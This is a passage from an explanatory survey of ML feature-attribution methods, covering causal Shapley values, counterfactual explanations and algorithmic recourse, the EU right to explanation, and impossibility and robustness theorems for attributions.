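where "diabetes" is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. Breakfast doesn't affect whether anyone has diabetes, but it changes what the reading means. With a reading of 135, a patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates has about a two-in-three chance of having diabetes. For one who ate 100 grams, the chance is below 1%, because the breakfast already explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe trace this to collider bias. Glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes, and two independent causes become associated once we know their common effect.

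Controlling for glucose here would show an effect that doesn't exist, so this example is an exception to advice from Dillon and colleagues. They suggest that when analysts aren't sure whether to control for a feature, it is generally safer to do so, because the usual harm is hiding part of a real effect.

Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the feature under study while setting all the others by intervention. The contribution of feature i to a coalition S is then

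E[ Y | xᵢ, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting glucose from outside breaks its connection with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast adds nothing and its attribution is zero. Glucose keeps its credit, including the part it gets for being more informative once we know about the breakfast. Because the method treats the feature under study differently from the others, the values generally don't add up to the output.

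The name, short for "causal context", can mislead. A positive value for glucose doesn't mean that high glucose causes diabetes, or that lowering glucose would cure it. The method uses causal knowledge to remove false associations, but those that remain aren't necessarily causal.

Martin and Haufe tested the new Shapley values. They first generated 3,000 random linear systems and measured how accounting for a second feature changed the importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's importance a lot, while intervening on it made no difference. In a simulation of diabetes with body mass index (BMI), glucose and average blood sugar, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI appear to lower the risk, and the new values reversed this.

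The third test used real measurements of eight proteins, with one of them as the outcome. For two of the others, the new values were closer than the ordinary ones to the association between that protein alone and the outcome. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins and the method is partly designed to produce this agreement. The method also assumes that the graph is known and there are no hidden confounders.

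### Learning the graph from data

Few people have a complete causal graph of their data. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to infer one in *Causal SHAP*. The PC algorithm, an established procedure, starts with links between all the variables and removes the link between any two that are independent once certain others are taken into account. It then works out the directions of the remaining links where it can. A second algorithm estimates each link's strength. *Causal SHAP* then calculates causal Shapley values from the graph, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total causal effect, and rescales the results to add up to the model's output minus its average output.

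The test used simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer. Both also make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the correct causal graph, and coffee's attribution was zero. A standard SHAP method gave coffee 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking. Shapley Flow also gave coffee zero, and asymmetric Shapley values gave it close to zero.

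The multiplying and rescaling can, however, reverse the signs of the attributions. In the simulation, each unit of smoking adds 2 to the risk and each unit of stress adds 1.2. If a model has learned exactly this, someone who is one unit above average on smoking and two units below average on stress would ordinarily get attributions of +2 for smoking and −2.4 for stress, which add up to −0.4. Multiplying these by the shares of the total effect, 0.625 and 0.375, gives +1.25 and −0.9, which add up to +0.35. To get back to −0.4, the method has to multiply both by a negative number. This gives about −1.43 for smoking and +1.03 for stress, so smoking more than average appears to lower this person's risk.

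Ng and colleagues also used two medical data sets, one on irritable bowel syndrome and one on colorectal cancer. They gave a model the features one at a time, from most to least important according to each method, and measured how well it could tell patients with the condition from those without. Causal SHAP narrowly scored highest on both. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.8594 against the runner-up's 0.8589 for irritable bowel syndrome, and 0.6271 against 0.6263 for colorectal cancer. Scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so these leads mean little. The test also rewards features that predict well, whether or not they are causes, so coffee could do well on it.

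A bigger worry is that the inferred graph may be wrong. Ng and colleagues assume that there are no hidden causes, which was true of their simulated data but is false for the subscribers. Bug reports and renewals remain associated whichever measured features we control for, because the customers' need for the product isn't one of them. The PC algorithm would therefore keep a link between the two. If it directed that link from bug reports to renewals, bug reports would again get credit, this time as a supposed cause of renewals.

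Even without hidden causes, data may not determine the direction of an arrow. If pay and savings are normally distributed and linearly related, no algorithm can determine from those two features alone which affects the other, yet the causal attribution to pay is 5 in one direction and 0 in the other. Martin and Haufe inferred the graphs in their first test from data, but they had generated those data with the kind of non-normal noise that their algorithm needs. Frye and colleagues say the performance of such algorithms is highly variable, and they want a subject expert to check any causal information before it is used in an attribution. They warn that incorrect information would cancel the benefit of the method.

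### Does someone who knows the graph need an attribution?

Even if the graph is right, calculating a causal Shapley value requires the effects of many interventions, and those effects may already answer the question. For the applicant, the analyst first finds that her pay is worth 10 points and her savings 12, then averages these into 5 and 7. If the question is what a change in pay would do, the answer is the 10, and the averaging is unnecessary.

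Wang and colleagues reply that a causal graph can answer a question about a specific change, but that summarising many such answers is a separate problem. Eight features form 256 coalitions, and nobody can take in 256 effects. This defence is fair when someone wants an overview of a system or wants to divide credit among several causes. Frye and colleagues' approach also avoids part of the objection, because it needs only a rough causal order, which wouldn't be enough to calculate the effects themselves.

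For someone choosing an action, the objection seems right. The manager considering discounts needs to know how many more customers would renew with a larger discount. The company could find out without a graph or an attribution, by giving larger discounts to a random selection of customers.

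## How do attributions differ from counterfactual explanations?

Someone refused a loan can't find out by experiment what a change would do. A counterfactual explanation gives part of the answer by naming a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without disclosing how the model works. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 but would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

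Ideally, the changed input is the one closest to the person's actual input. Wachter and colleagues find it by solving

min over x′, max over λ:  λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's input, x′ is a candidate for the changed input, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. The first term penalises candidates that don't produce the desired output, and the second penalises candidates far from x. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. This resembles training a model, except that the model stays fixed and the input changes.

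The answer depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical variation in the data, its median absolute deviation (MAD), and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The suggested distance tends to give counterfactuals that change only a few features. One test used a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The goal was to find what would have made the prediction average for a student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a better than average prediction. Ordinary squared distance gave an answer that included an impossible grade average of −1.6, while the suggested distance only lowered the exam score to 32.4.

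For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual explanation also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the input.

For the lender who requires a high income and a clean record, the nearest approved input is easy to find:

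| Refused applicant | Attributions (income, record) | Smallest change that gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, clean record | −0.375, +0.125 | A high income |
| Low income, bad record | −0.125, −0.125 | A high income and a clean record |

The second applicant would have to change more to be approved, yet her attributions are closer to zero because either of her failings alone is enough for a refusal. The smaller attribution to her income does not mean that her income is a smaller obstacle than the first applicant's.

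### Scores, sums and rankings

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, name three differences between SHAP and counterfactual explanations. One is that SHAP normally explains a model's score, while a counterfactual explanation concerns the decision based on that score. This difference doesn't appear in the lender's rule, which outputs only the decision. Watson (2021) gives an example where it does in *Rational Shapley Values*. Ruth's predicted chance of success is 0.73, the bank requires 0.74, and the average applicant has 0.70. Her attributions against the average add up to +0.03, so they explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why the bank refused her.

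Attributions also have to add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, while a counterfactual explanation doesn't divide a total among the features. Some researchers turn counterfactuals into importance scores by generating several for the same person and counting how often each feature changes, but these scores don't have to add up to any particular total.

Third, attributions rank features, while a single counterfactual only separates the features that change from those that don't. In an example adapted from Albini and colleagues, a lender's rule requires a high income, plus either a guarantor or both savings and a permanent job. An approved applicant meets all four conditions. The counterfactual is a refused applicant who meets none of them and also has a different postcode, which the rule ignores.

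| Feature | Shapley value | Equal share of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 7/12 | 1/5 |
| Guarantor | 3/12 | 1/5 |
| Savings | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| Permanent job | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| Postcode | 0 | 1/5 |

This counterfactual isn't the nearest one, since losing the high income alone would be enough for a refusal. But software may well return counterfactuals with unnecessary changes, for example to make the changed case more realistic. A list of changed features then doesn't show that the postcode is irrelevant.

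### A changed input or a changed life

The word "counterfactual" has another meaning in the study of causes, as Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out. There, a counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened in this particular case if someone had intervened to change something. The corresponding probability is

P( Y_do(X = x′) = y′ | X = x, Y = y )

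A counterfactual probability is the probability that Y would have been y′ if X had been set to x′, given that X was actually x and Y was actually y. Calculating it for a question about the world, such as what would have happened if an applicant had taken a different job, requires a causal model.

Wachter and colleagues' explanations only concern changes to the model's input. Their definition holds all the other features constant, and they say they use no causal model. They argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to ordinary people. They also expect people to use the explanations to check their data for mistakes. This second argument is good because correcting a mistyped income on a form doesn't change anything else on it.

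It is less convincing when a person wants recourse, meaning something she can do to get a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender who approves applicants when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, which gives $200,000. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that

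savings = 0.3 × salary + u

where u stands for everything else that affects savings. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate. Her present figures give u = 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. Next, we set her salary to a new value, say $85,000. Finally, the equation gives her new savings, 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her total is now 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The counterfactual explanation recommended a raise of $25,000 because it assumed that her savings would stay the same.

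In other cases the recommended action doesn't work at all. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who use a model to choose a site for a rice paddy. The model may predict a better harvest at a higher altitude if every other input stays the same. But higher sites are colder, so moving the paddy also changes the temperature input, and the prediction may not improve. Similarly, if a lender also considers length of employment, an applicant who changes jobs to reach a recommended salary could be refused again because she has just started the new job.

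Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the recommended features is, in general, sure to work only if those features don't affect any of the model's other inputs. They therefore propose searching over actions instead of inputs:

minimise cost(A)  subject to  h(x after action A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the decision, and a causal model gives the person's features after the action. For a 32-year-old man in data on German borrowers, following one counterfactual explanation in effect meant waiting six years, while the causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 people with unfavourable decisions, actions based on counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than the causal method's actions when the decisions came from a logistic regression, and 65% more when they came from a decision tree.

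A search that correctly accounts for knock-on effects can't do worse than one that ignores them, so only the size of the reduction in effort is informative. Karimi and colleagues estimated their causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data. If those equations are wrong, the advice that appears to require less effort may fail. Karimi and colleagues recommend calling the usual explanations "contrastive", as Bjøru and colleagues do. That would prevent some confusion, though "counterfactual explanation" remains the common name.

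Advice can also change the model's prediction without improving the outcome it predicts. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer's model that predicts the risk of insuring a car. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so the model gives minivans a better rating. A driver who buys one gets the better rating without driving any more carefully. If many people follow this advice, minivans stop being a sign of careful driving. The insurer's next model will then no longer give minivans a better rating, and people who bought one for the rating will have wasted their money.

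König and colleagues would recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. This requires a complete causal model that includes the outcome. They also offer a looser version that allows changes only to causes of the outcome. It works under certain assumptions if the causal graph is known.

One objection is that such advice hides a weakness in the model, because it doesn't reveal that buying a minivan would change the model's decision. König and colleagues reply that auditors and people who want to contest a decision should get a separate explanation that is faithful to the model. This seems right, and it suggests that Wachter and colleagues' three aims may need more than one kind of explanation.

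### Counterfactual cases as the reference

Several researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of explanation. The simplest way is to compute Shapley values as usual but use counterfactual cases as the reference. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, call this Counterfactual SHAP. For a refused applicant, the reference is a set of similar people whom the model approves. In the lender's population, all approved applicants have a high income and a clean record, so the attributions are:

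| Refused applicant | Compared with everyone | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, clean record | −0.375, +0.125 | −1, 0 |
| Low income, bad record | −0.125, −0.125 | −0.5, −0.5 |

These attributions are closer to the counterfactual explanations. The first applicant's record now gets an attribution of zero, and the second applicant's two failings share the attribution. Each applicant's attributions now sum to −1, the whole difference between refusal and approval.

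They still don't show whether the second applicant has to change both features. Suppose a more lenient lender approves anyone with a high income or a clean record. It would still refuse her, but either change alone would be enough. One of the two nearest approved cases differs from her only in income, which gives (−1, 0), and the other only in her record, which gives (0, −1). The average is again (−0.5, −0.5), so Counterfactual SHAP gives her the same numbers as it does for the strict lender, which requires both changes.

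The numbers also don't show whether a feature should go up or down. Albini and colleagues therefore add an arrow for each feature, pointing from the person's value towards the average value among the counterfactual cases. This helps when those cases all lie on the same side of the person's value. If some are higher and others lower, their average could be close to the person's value, and the arrow would mean little.

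Counterfactual SHAP was tested on three public data sets, with each person's 100 nearest neighbours with the opposite decision as the reference. Each attribution method was scored by how useful its numbers were for finding ways to change the decision. Counterfactual SHAP did best, as expected, because its reference already contains nearby cases with the desired decision.

### When the two give the same numbers

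In their 2023 paper, Albini and colleagues prove that an attribution and a count of counterfactual changes can be exactly equal. This requires one adjustment for each of the three differences:

- The value function uses the yes-or-no decision instead of the score.
- Each counterfactual has a total credit of 1, which its changed features share equally.
- Every change in a counterfactual is needed, so putting back any of the person's original values restores the original decision.

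The applicant with a low income and a bad record shows why this works. We start from the approved applicant's values and replace them with hers one at a time. Whichever of the two features changes first causes the refusal, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the total. The total is negative because the lender codes refusal as 0. With c changed features like these, each comes first in 1/c of the orders and gets 1/c of the total, which is an equal share.

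The third condition is strict. Any counterfactual can be cut down to one that meets it, but there may be several ways to do so. For the applicant who meets all four conditions of the more complicated rule, the necessary changes could be losing the high income alone, or losing the guarantor together with either the savings or the job. Income gets all the credit if we choose the first option and none if we choose the second. Either way, the two methods agree, but the finer ranking of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12 is lost.

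Albini and colleagues also measured how much each adjustment changes the ranking of features, using 1,000 cases and a scale on which 1 means an identical order. Making the shares add up to 1 hardly changed the ranking (0.97 to 0.99). Using the decision instead of the score changed it a little (0.89, or 0.94 to 0.97 once every change was necessary). Removing unnecessary changes had a much larger effect, with agreement of 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley values and 0.03 to 0.77 for the counts. So on some data, the ranking by counts came mostly from changes that the new decision didn't need.

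### References that fit the person asking

Watson's rational Shapley values go further than Counterfactual SHAP by choosing the reference according to what the person wants and believes. The person names the outcome to compare with and any features to hold fixed. Different candidate references can give different attributions, which may lead the person to choose different actions. The best reference is the one whose attributions lead to the action with the highest expected benefit.

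Watson illustrates this with two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, whose recorded data are identical. Bert doesn't want to give up bread and pasta, so he would prefer a low-fat diet, while Ernie loves meat and would prefer to cut carbohydrates. Their attributions are calculated with different references. For Bert, the attributions are 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, and for Ernie they are 43 and 67. Bert's explanation therefore emphasises weight, which a low-fat diet reduces slightly better, and Ernie's emphasises blood pressure, which a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers.

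The model responds to both men's data in the same way, so the two explanations differ only in their comparison groups. Watson says that improving either weight or blood pressure would be enough to change the prediction. This counterfactual claim is the most useful fact for both patients, and the attributions don't provide it.

Ruth's case is similar. Compared with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics, the length of her loan counts against her (−0.115 in log-odds), and the amount she wants to borrow counts slightly in her favour (+0.061). Her loan is about twice the typical length for that group, so asking for a shorter one seems sensible. But the attribution doesn't show how much shorter it would have to be, as a counterfactual explanation would.

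Watson proves that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy the usual axioms plus "rationality", which requires that no other reference would give the person a higher expected benefit. The usual axioms leave the choice of reference open. Rationality narrows that choice, but it doesn't distinguish between references that would benefit the person equally.

People could try one reference after another until they find an explanation they like. Watson replies that sometimes no cases fit the description, that small comparison groups give visibly unstable results, and that stating the reference openly lets others object. The last reply is the strongest, but it works only if someone checks the reference.

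### How far they disagree on real data

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of explanation on data about income, LendingClub loans and German credit. They generated attributions with LIME and SHAP, and counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, which looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another.

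One test checked whether changing a highly ranked feature is enough to change the decision. In each of 200 cases, the software could change only one of the top three features and was asked for up to eight different counterfactuals. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three produced more than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often they produced less than 30%. When the software could change all the features outside the top three, it succeeded almost every time.

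This comparison is somewhat unfair to the top features because the software could change 17 lower-ranked features together but only one top feature at a time. A feature with few possible values also can't produce eight different counterfactuals on its own. In the LendingClub data, LIME usually ranked the company's own loan grade first, and changing the grade alone was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual. The success rate fell quickly as more counterfactuals were requested.

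A second test doesn't have this problem. Mothilal and colleagues held one top feature at its actual value and let the software change everything else. In the income and German credit data, it still found almost all the counterfactuals. So even the feature with the largest attribution rarely has to change for someone to get a different decision. A simple example of theirs shows how this can happen. A model outputs 1 when

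0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5

and both features, which range from 0 to 1, are at 1. The first feature has a much larger weight and gets a much larger attribution. But the total is only 0.05 above the threshold, so lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.49 is enough to change the output.

A feature can also be scored by how often it changes in the counterfactuals that DiCE generates. In the German credit data, the correlation between these scores and those of LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25 and sometimes negative. In 98% of cases, the two features with the highest DiCE scores were the number of existing loans at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

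Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of counterfactual method, not from the difference between counterfactuals and attributions. DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, so it may change features that other counterfactuals leave alone, and Albini and colleagues' results show that unnecessary changes can badly distort such counts. Wachter and colleagues' method also gave scores closer to those of LIME and SHAP than to DiCE's. The DiCE result therefore doesn't establish that LIME missed the two most important features.

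The methods' rankings differed even more for a model with over 200 features that predicts hospital admission. DiCE ranked triage information highest, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features. Mothilal and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of explanation, which is sensible as long as the reader knows what each one means.

### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but they hoped companies would offer counterfactual explanations anyway. In 2025, the EU's highest court found that there is such a right.

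In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, and the dispute over what the company had to provide reached the Court of Justice.

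The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The right's main purpose is to let them express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For credit profiling like this, the Court said the national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result.

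This comes close to describing a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't name a method, and the word "could" leaves the decision to the national court. An attribution on its own doesn't contain this information. For example, the applicant who fails both conditions gets −0.5 for each feature whether she has to change both or only one.

But the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision, and a counterfactual explanation may not show them this. The refused applicant with a clean record would learn that a high income would have been enough for approval. Even if the lender changed her income and her record one at a time and told her the results, her record would seem to play no part, because at her income it never changes the decision. The ordinary attribution of +0.125 to her record does show that the lender uses it.

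## Can an attribution predict how the output would change?

For a large family of methods, including marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients, an attribution does not reliably show which change would alter a decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if we know only that a model belongs to a rich class, such as neural networks, any rule for predicting its behaviour near a case from the attribution alone does no better than guessing in the worst case. Someone who has an attribution but no counterfactual explanation therefore cannot safely assume that a feature with a large negative number is worth changing, or that a feature near zero can be ignored.

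### Reading an attribution as a test

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its actual value and the others stay fixed. Someone seeking recourse needs to know whether the output rises or falls, and someone checking for a spurious feature, such as a watermark that an image classifier may rely on, needs to know whether the output changes at all.

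Bilodeau and colleagues treat each question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output is flat near the case, and the alternative that it varies significantly. A test is any rule that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst.

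A perfect test scores 1 on both. A coin that rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time, whatever the attribution, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two always add up to 1 for a coin, however biased it is. The theorem states that no test based on these attributions does better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The attribution method must be complete. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The class of models must include functions made of straight segments, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

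### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Suppose the case is at x = 0 and the reference is −2 or 2 with equal chance. Here are three models, with straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising through the case | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Falling through the case | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
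| Flat around the case | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is 0 − (−1) = +1 for all three models.

Someone who sees the +1 therefore has to treat the rising and falling models alike. If they answer "rising" with probability 0.8, they are right 80% of the time about the rising model and 20% of the time about the falling one. These two accuracies add up to 100% whatever probability they use.

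Models that behave identically near the case can also get different attributions. If the rising model's output at −2 and 2 were 1 instead of −1, its attribution would be −1, even though its behavior between −1 and 1 would be the same. If its output at −2 and 2 were 0, its attribution would be 0, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the feature.

Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If we add any function of the other features to each of the three models above, the attribution to x stays at +1.

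The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The gradient distinguishes the three models, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0 at the case. But it describes each model only close to the case, and increasing x to 2 in the rising model would make the output lower than it was at the case.

### Trained networks and direct queries

The worst case described by a theorem may never occur in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features, and checked how well the attributions predicted the networks' behaviour. Their examples include the recourse question on wine-quality data and the spurious-feature question on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

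The combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to the line for random guessing. Some tests were more than 50% accurate, but guessing can be too when one answer is more common. If the output rises in 80% of cases, always answering "rising" is right 80% of the time. No test beat this kind of guessing. For people who use attributions, this is more worrying than the theorem, because nobody designed these networks to defeat the methods.

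The alternative they recommend is to change the feature and see what the model does. To test whether the output is flat, we can try n random values of the feature near its actual value. If the model is flat, the output never changes, so the specificity is 1. If it isn't flat, each try has some probability p of landing where the output differs, so

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The number of queries needed to find a bump depends on how quickly the output can change. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of the feature, a bump of height ε inside the range we are testing must be at least 2ε/L wide. With L = 1 and a range 2 units wide, a bump of height 0.05 takes up at least 5% of the range. Finding it takes 59 queries for a 95% probability of success and 90 for 99%. If the output could change ten times as fast, the bump could be a tenth as wide, and finding it with 95% probability would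 take about 600 queries.

Without a limit on L, no number of queries is sure to find a narrow spike. The theorem about attributions assumes no such limit, but the comparison is still fair for the table. The outputs there never change by more than 2 per unit, and knowing that would not help someone who has only the +1.

Testing feature changes directly on the model can also take fewer queries than computing an attribution. Fifty-nine queries for each of 16 features come to 944, while each of the SHAP runs on 16 features described earlier took roughly 100,000. The difference shrinks if we want to know about features changing together, because 16 features form 120 pairs. Someone refused a loan usually can't query the lender's model, but the lender can do it for them.

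### Simple models

If a model is linear, an attribution predicts how the output would change, because dividing a feature's marginal attribution by the distance of the feature's value from its mean gives the feature's coefficient. This fails only when the value is exactly at the mean.

An attribution can also predict the direction of change if we know that the model's output either never falls or never rises as the feature increases. If a Shapley attribution uses a single reference case in which the feature has a lower value, a positive attribution means that the output rises with the feature, and a negative one means that it falls. This doesn't work when the reference is a whole population, because comparisons with higher and lower values push the attribution in opposite directions.

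Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this observation into a general theory. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. In their framework, a user starts with all the models that fit the user's prior knowledge and give the observed prediction. The explanation rules out some of these models. It counts as informative only if the remaining models can sort a random sample of other cases into yes and no in fewer ways than the original set could.

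This is a weak requirement, since the explanation doesn't have to answer any particular question. Marginal SHAP values still don't meet it if the model could be any decision tree, but they become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. In a tree with a single split, for example, only the feature it splits on can get a nonzero attribution, so a user who sees that attribution knows that no other feature affects any decision. A deep tree can have dozens of splits on every feature, so a user who saw the same attributions could rule out very little.

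Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. For smooth models in general, learning that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval implies nothing about whether £46,000 would be. It can imply something if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem.

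So somebody has to supply a fact about the model along with the explanation, such as the depth of the tree or a limit on the model's slope, because the user can't get this fact from the explanation. Günther and colleagues think leaving it out may matter little when engineers are exploring data or debugging code, but may matter a good deal in safety-critical and legal settings, where people expect explanations they can rely on.

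### Were attributions meant for this?

One could object that all these results test attributions on a task they weren't built for. The +1 in the three-model example correctly measures how far the output at the case exceeds the average output at the reference points, and the definition of an attribution doesn't involve small changes to the case. The objection is sound as a defence of the arithmetic.

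But people do use attributions to predict how an output would change. In the United States, lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, partly so that applicants can improve their chances. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025), lenders typically list the features with the largest scores from a method such as SHAP or LIME. The paper calls these "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed features wouldn't get the applicant approved.

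In one example, a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data refused a person's application. The four features with the largest SHAP values were the person's history of late payments, credit utilisation, age and number of dependants. Three of these count as unchangeable, and no change to credit utilisation alone would have led to approval. Monthly income and having multiple credit lines were not among the four, but changing either one could have changed the decision.

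Sometimes an applicant can do nothing to get approved. Cheon and colleagues describe a data set of 160 people with two features, whether someone is 60 or older and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. The most accurate model approves only people under 60 with such savings, who make up a quarter of the data. For a refused applicant who is 60 or older and has less than 60,000 saved, the marginal Shapley values are −1/8 for age and −1/8 for savings. A letter based on these values would list both as equally important reasons, although no amount of saving would get someone of that age approved.

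Cheon and colleagues replace the attribution with a responsiveness score, which is the share of a feature's possible changes that would lead to the desired decision, such as loan approval. To calculate it, the lender lists the possible changes to each feature (age can't be lowered, for instance) and their known effects on other features, then runs all of these changes or a sample of them through the model.

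For the lender who requires both a high income and a clean record, the applicant who lacks only the income gets a responsiveness score of 1 for income and 0 for her record. The applicant who fails both conditions gets 0 for each, since neither change alone would get her approved. Under the more lenient lender, who accepts either condition, she gets 1 for each. Her responsiveness scores therefore differ between the two lenders, whereas Counterfactual SHAP gave her −0.5 for each feature under both. The responsiveness scores still don't show her that changing both features would satisfy the strict lender.

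### Recourse and robustness

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, so that a tiny change in the input doesn't produce a very different explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no single attribution method can be robust and also provide recourse for every model.

A user can read an attribution as a direction in which to move the features, raising those with positive numbers and lowering those with negative ones. The user can move only a limited distance and wants the output to improve by some minimum amount. A method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a large enough improvement whenever one is within reach. If none is within reach, the method may return anything. Robustness here means continuity, so the attribution can't jump as the input changes gradually. A theorem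 states that, for any reasonable way of measuring the improvement, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The problem arises even in a simple model. Suppose the output is x², and a user can move x by up to 1 and wants the output to rise by at least 0.5. Below x = −0.25, only lowering x works, so the attribution must be negative to indicate the right direction. Above x = 0.25, only raising x works, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between these values, where it gives the user no direction even though either one would work.

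One of the researchers had a similar problem when the Dutch railways' website kept rejecting a photograph for a new card. Fokkema and colleagues imitated the website with a rule that accepts a picture if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. The rule squares the difference, so a darker background can work as well as a lighter one. They explained the rule's decisions with several methods. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME indicated a change that would help. For another, every method gave all the pixels the same number, but changing all the pixels equally doesn't change the contrast.

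Counterfactual explanations that name the nearest accepted input always offer recourse, so they cannot be continuous. Suppose the lenient lender approves anyone who reaches the threshold on either income or credit score, measured in comparable units. An applicant who is 1.0 short on income and 1.1 short on credit score should raise her income. Another applicant with almost the same shortfalls, 1.1 on income and 1.0 on credit score, should raise her credit score instead.

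Both pieces of advice are correct, and it isn't clear that either applicant has a complaint. Fokkema and colleagues agree that recourse should come first when the two goals conflict, but they warn against dismissing the jumps as rare. Even if the points with more than one nearest accepted input take up no area, everyone close to such a point has a neighbour who gets very different advice.

The conflict can be avoided if the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. There is then always exactly one nearest accepted input, and it changes smoothly as the applicant's inputs change. The strict lender's region is convex because applicants must reach both thresholds, but the lenient lender's is not. Few models are this simple, and adding a single squared feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back.

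It may be more practical to change what counts as an explanation. An explanation can use a more abstract feature, so that everyone with a rejected photograph is told to increase the contrast. Or it can list several options. The two applicants would then both learn that either a higher income or a better credit score would be enough, and their explanations would be nearly the same. Listing options seems better for people, since it also lets them choose the easier change.

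### Intervening inside a language model

All these tests change a model's inputs. Researchers also apply attribution methods to features inside a model, where they can intervene directly and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represented the activity of one layer of the model using 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time.

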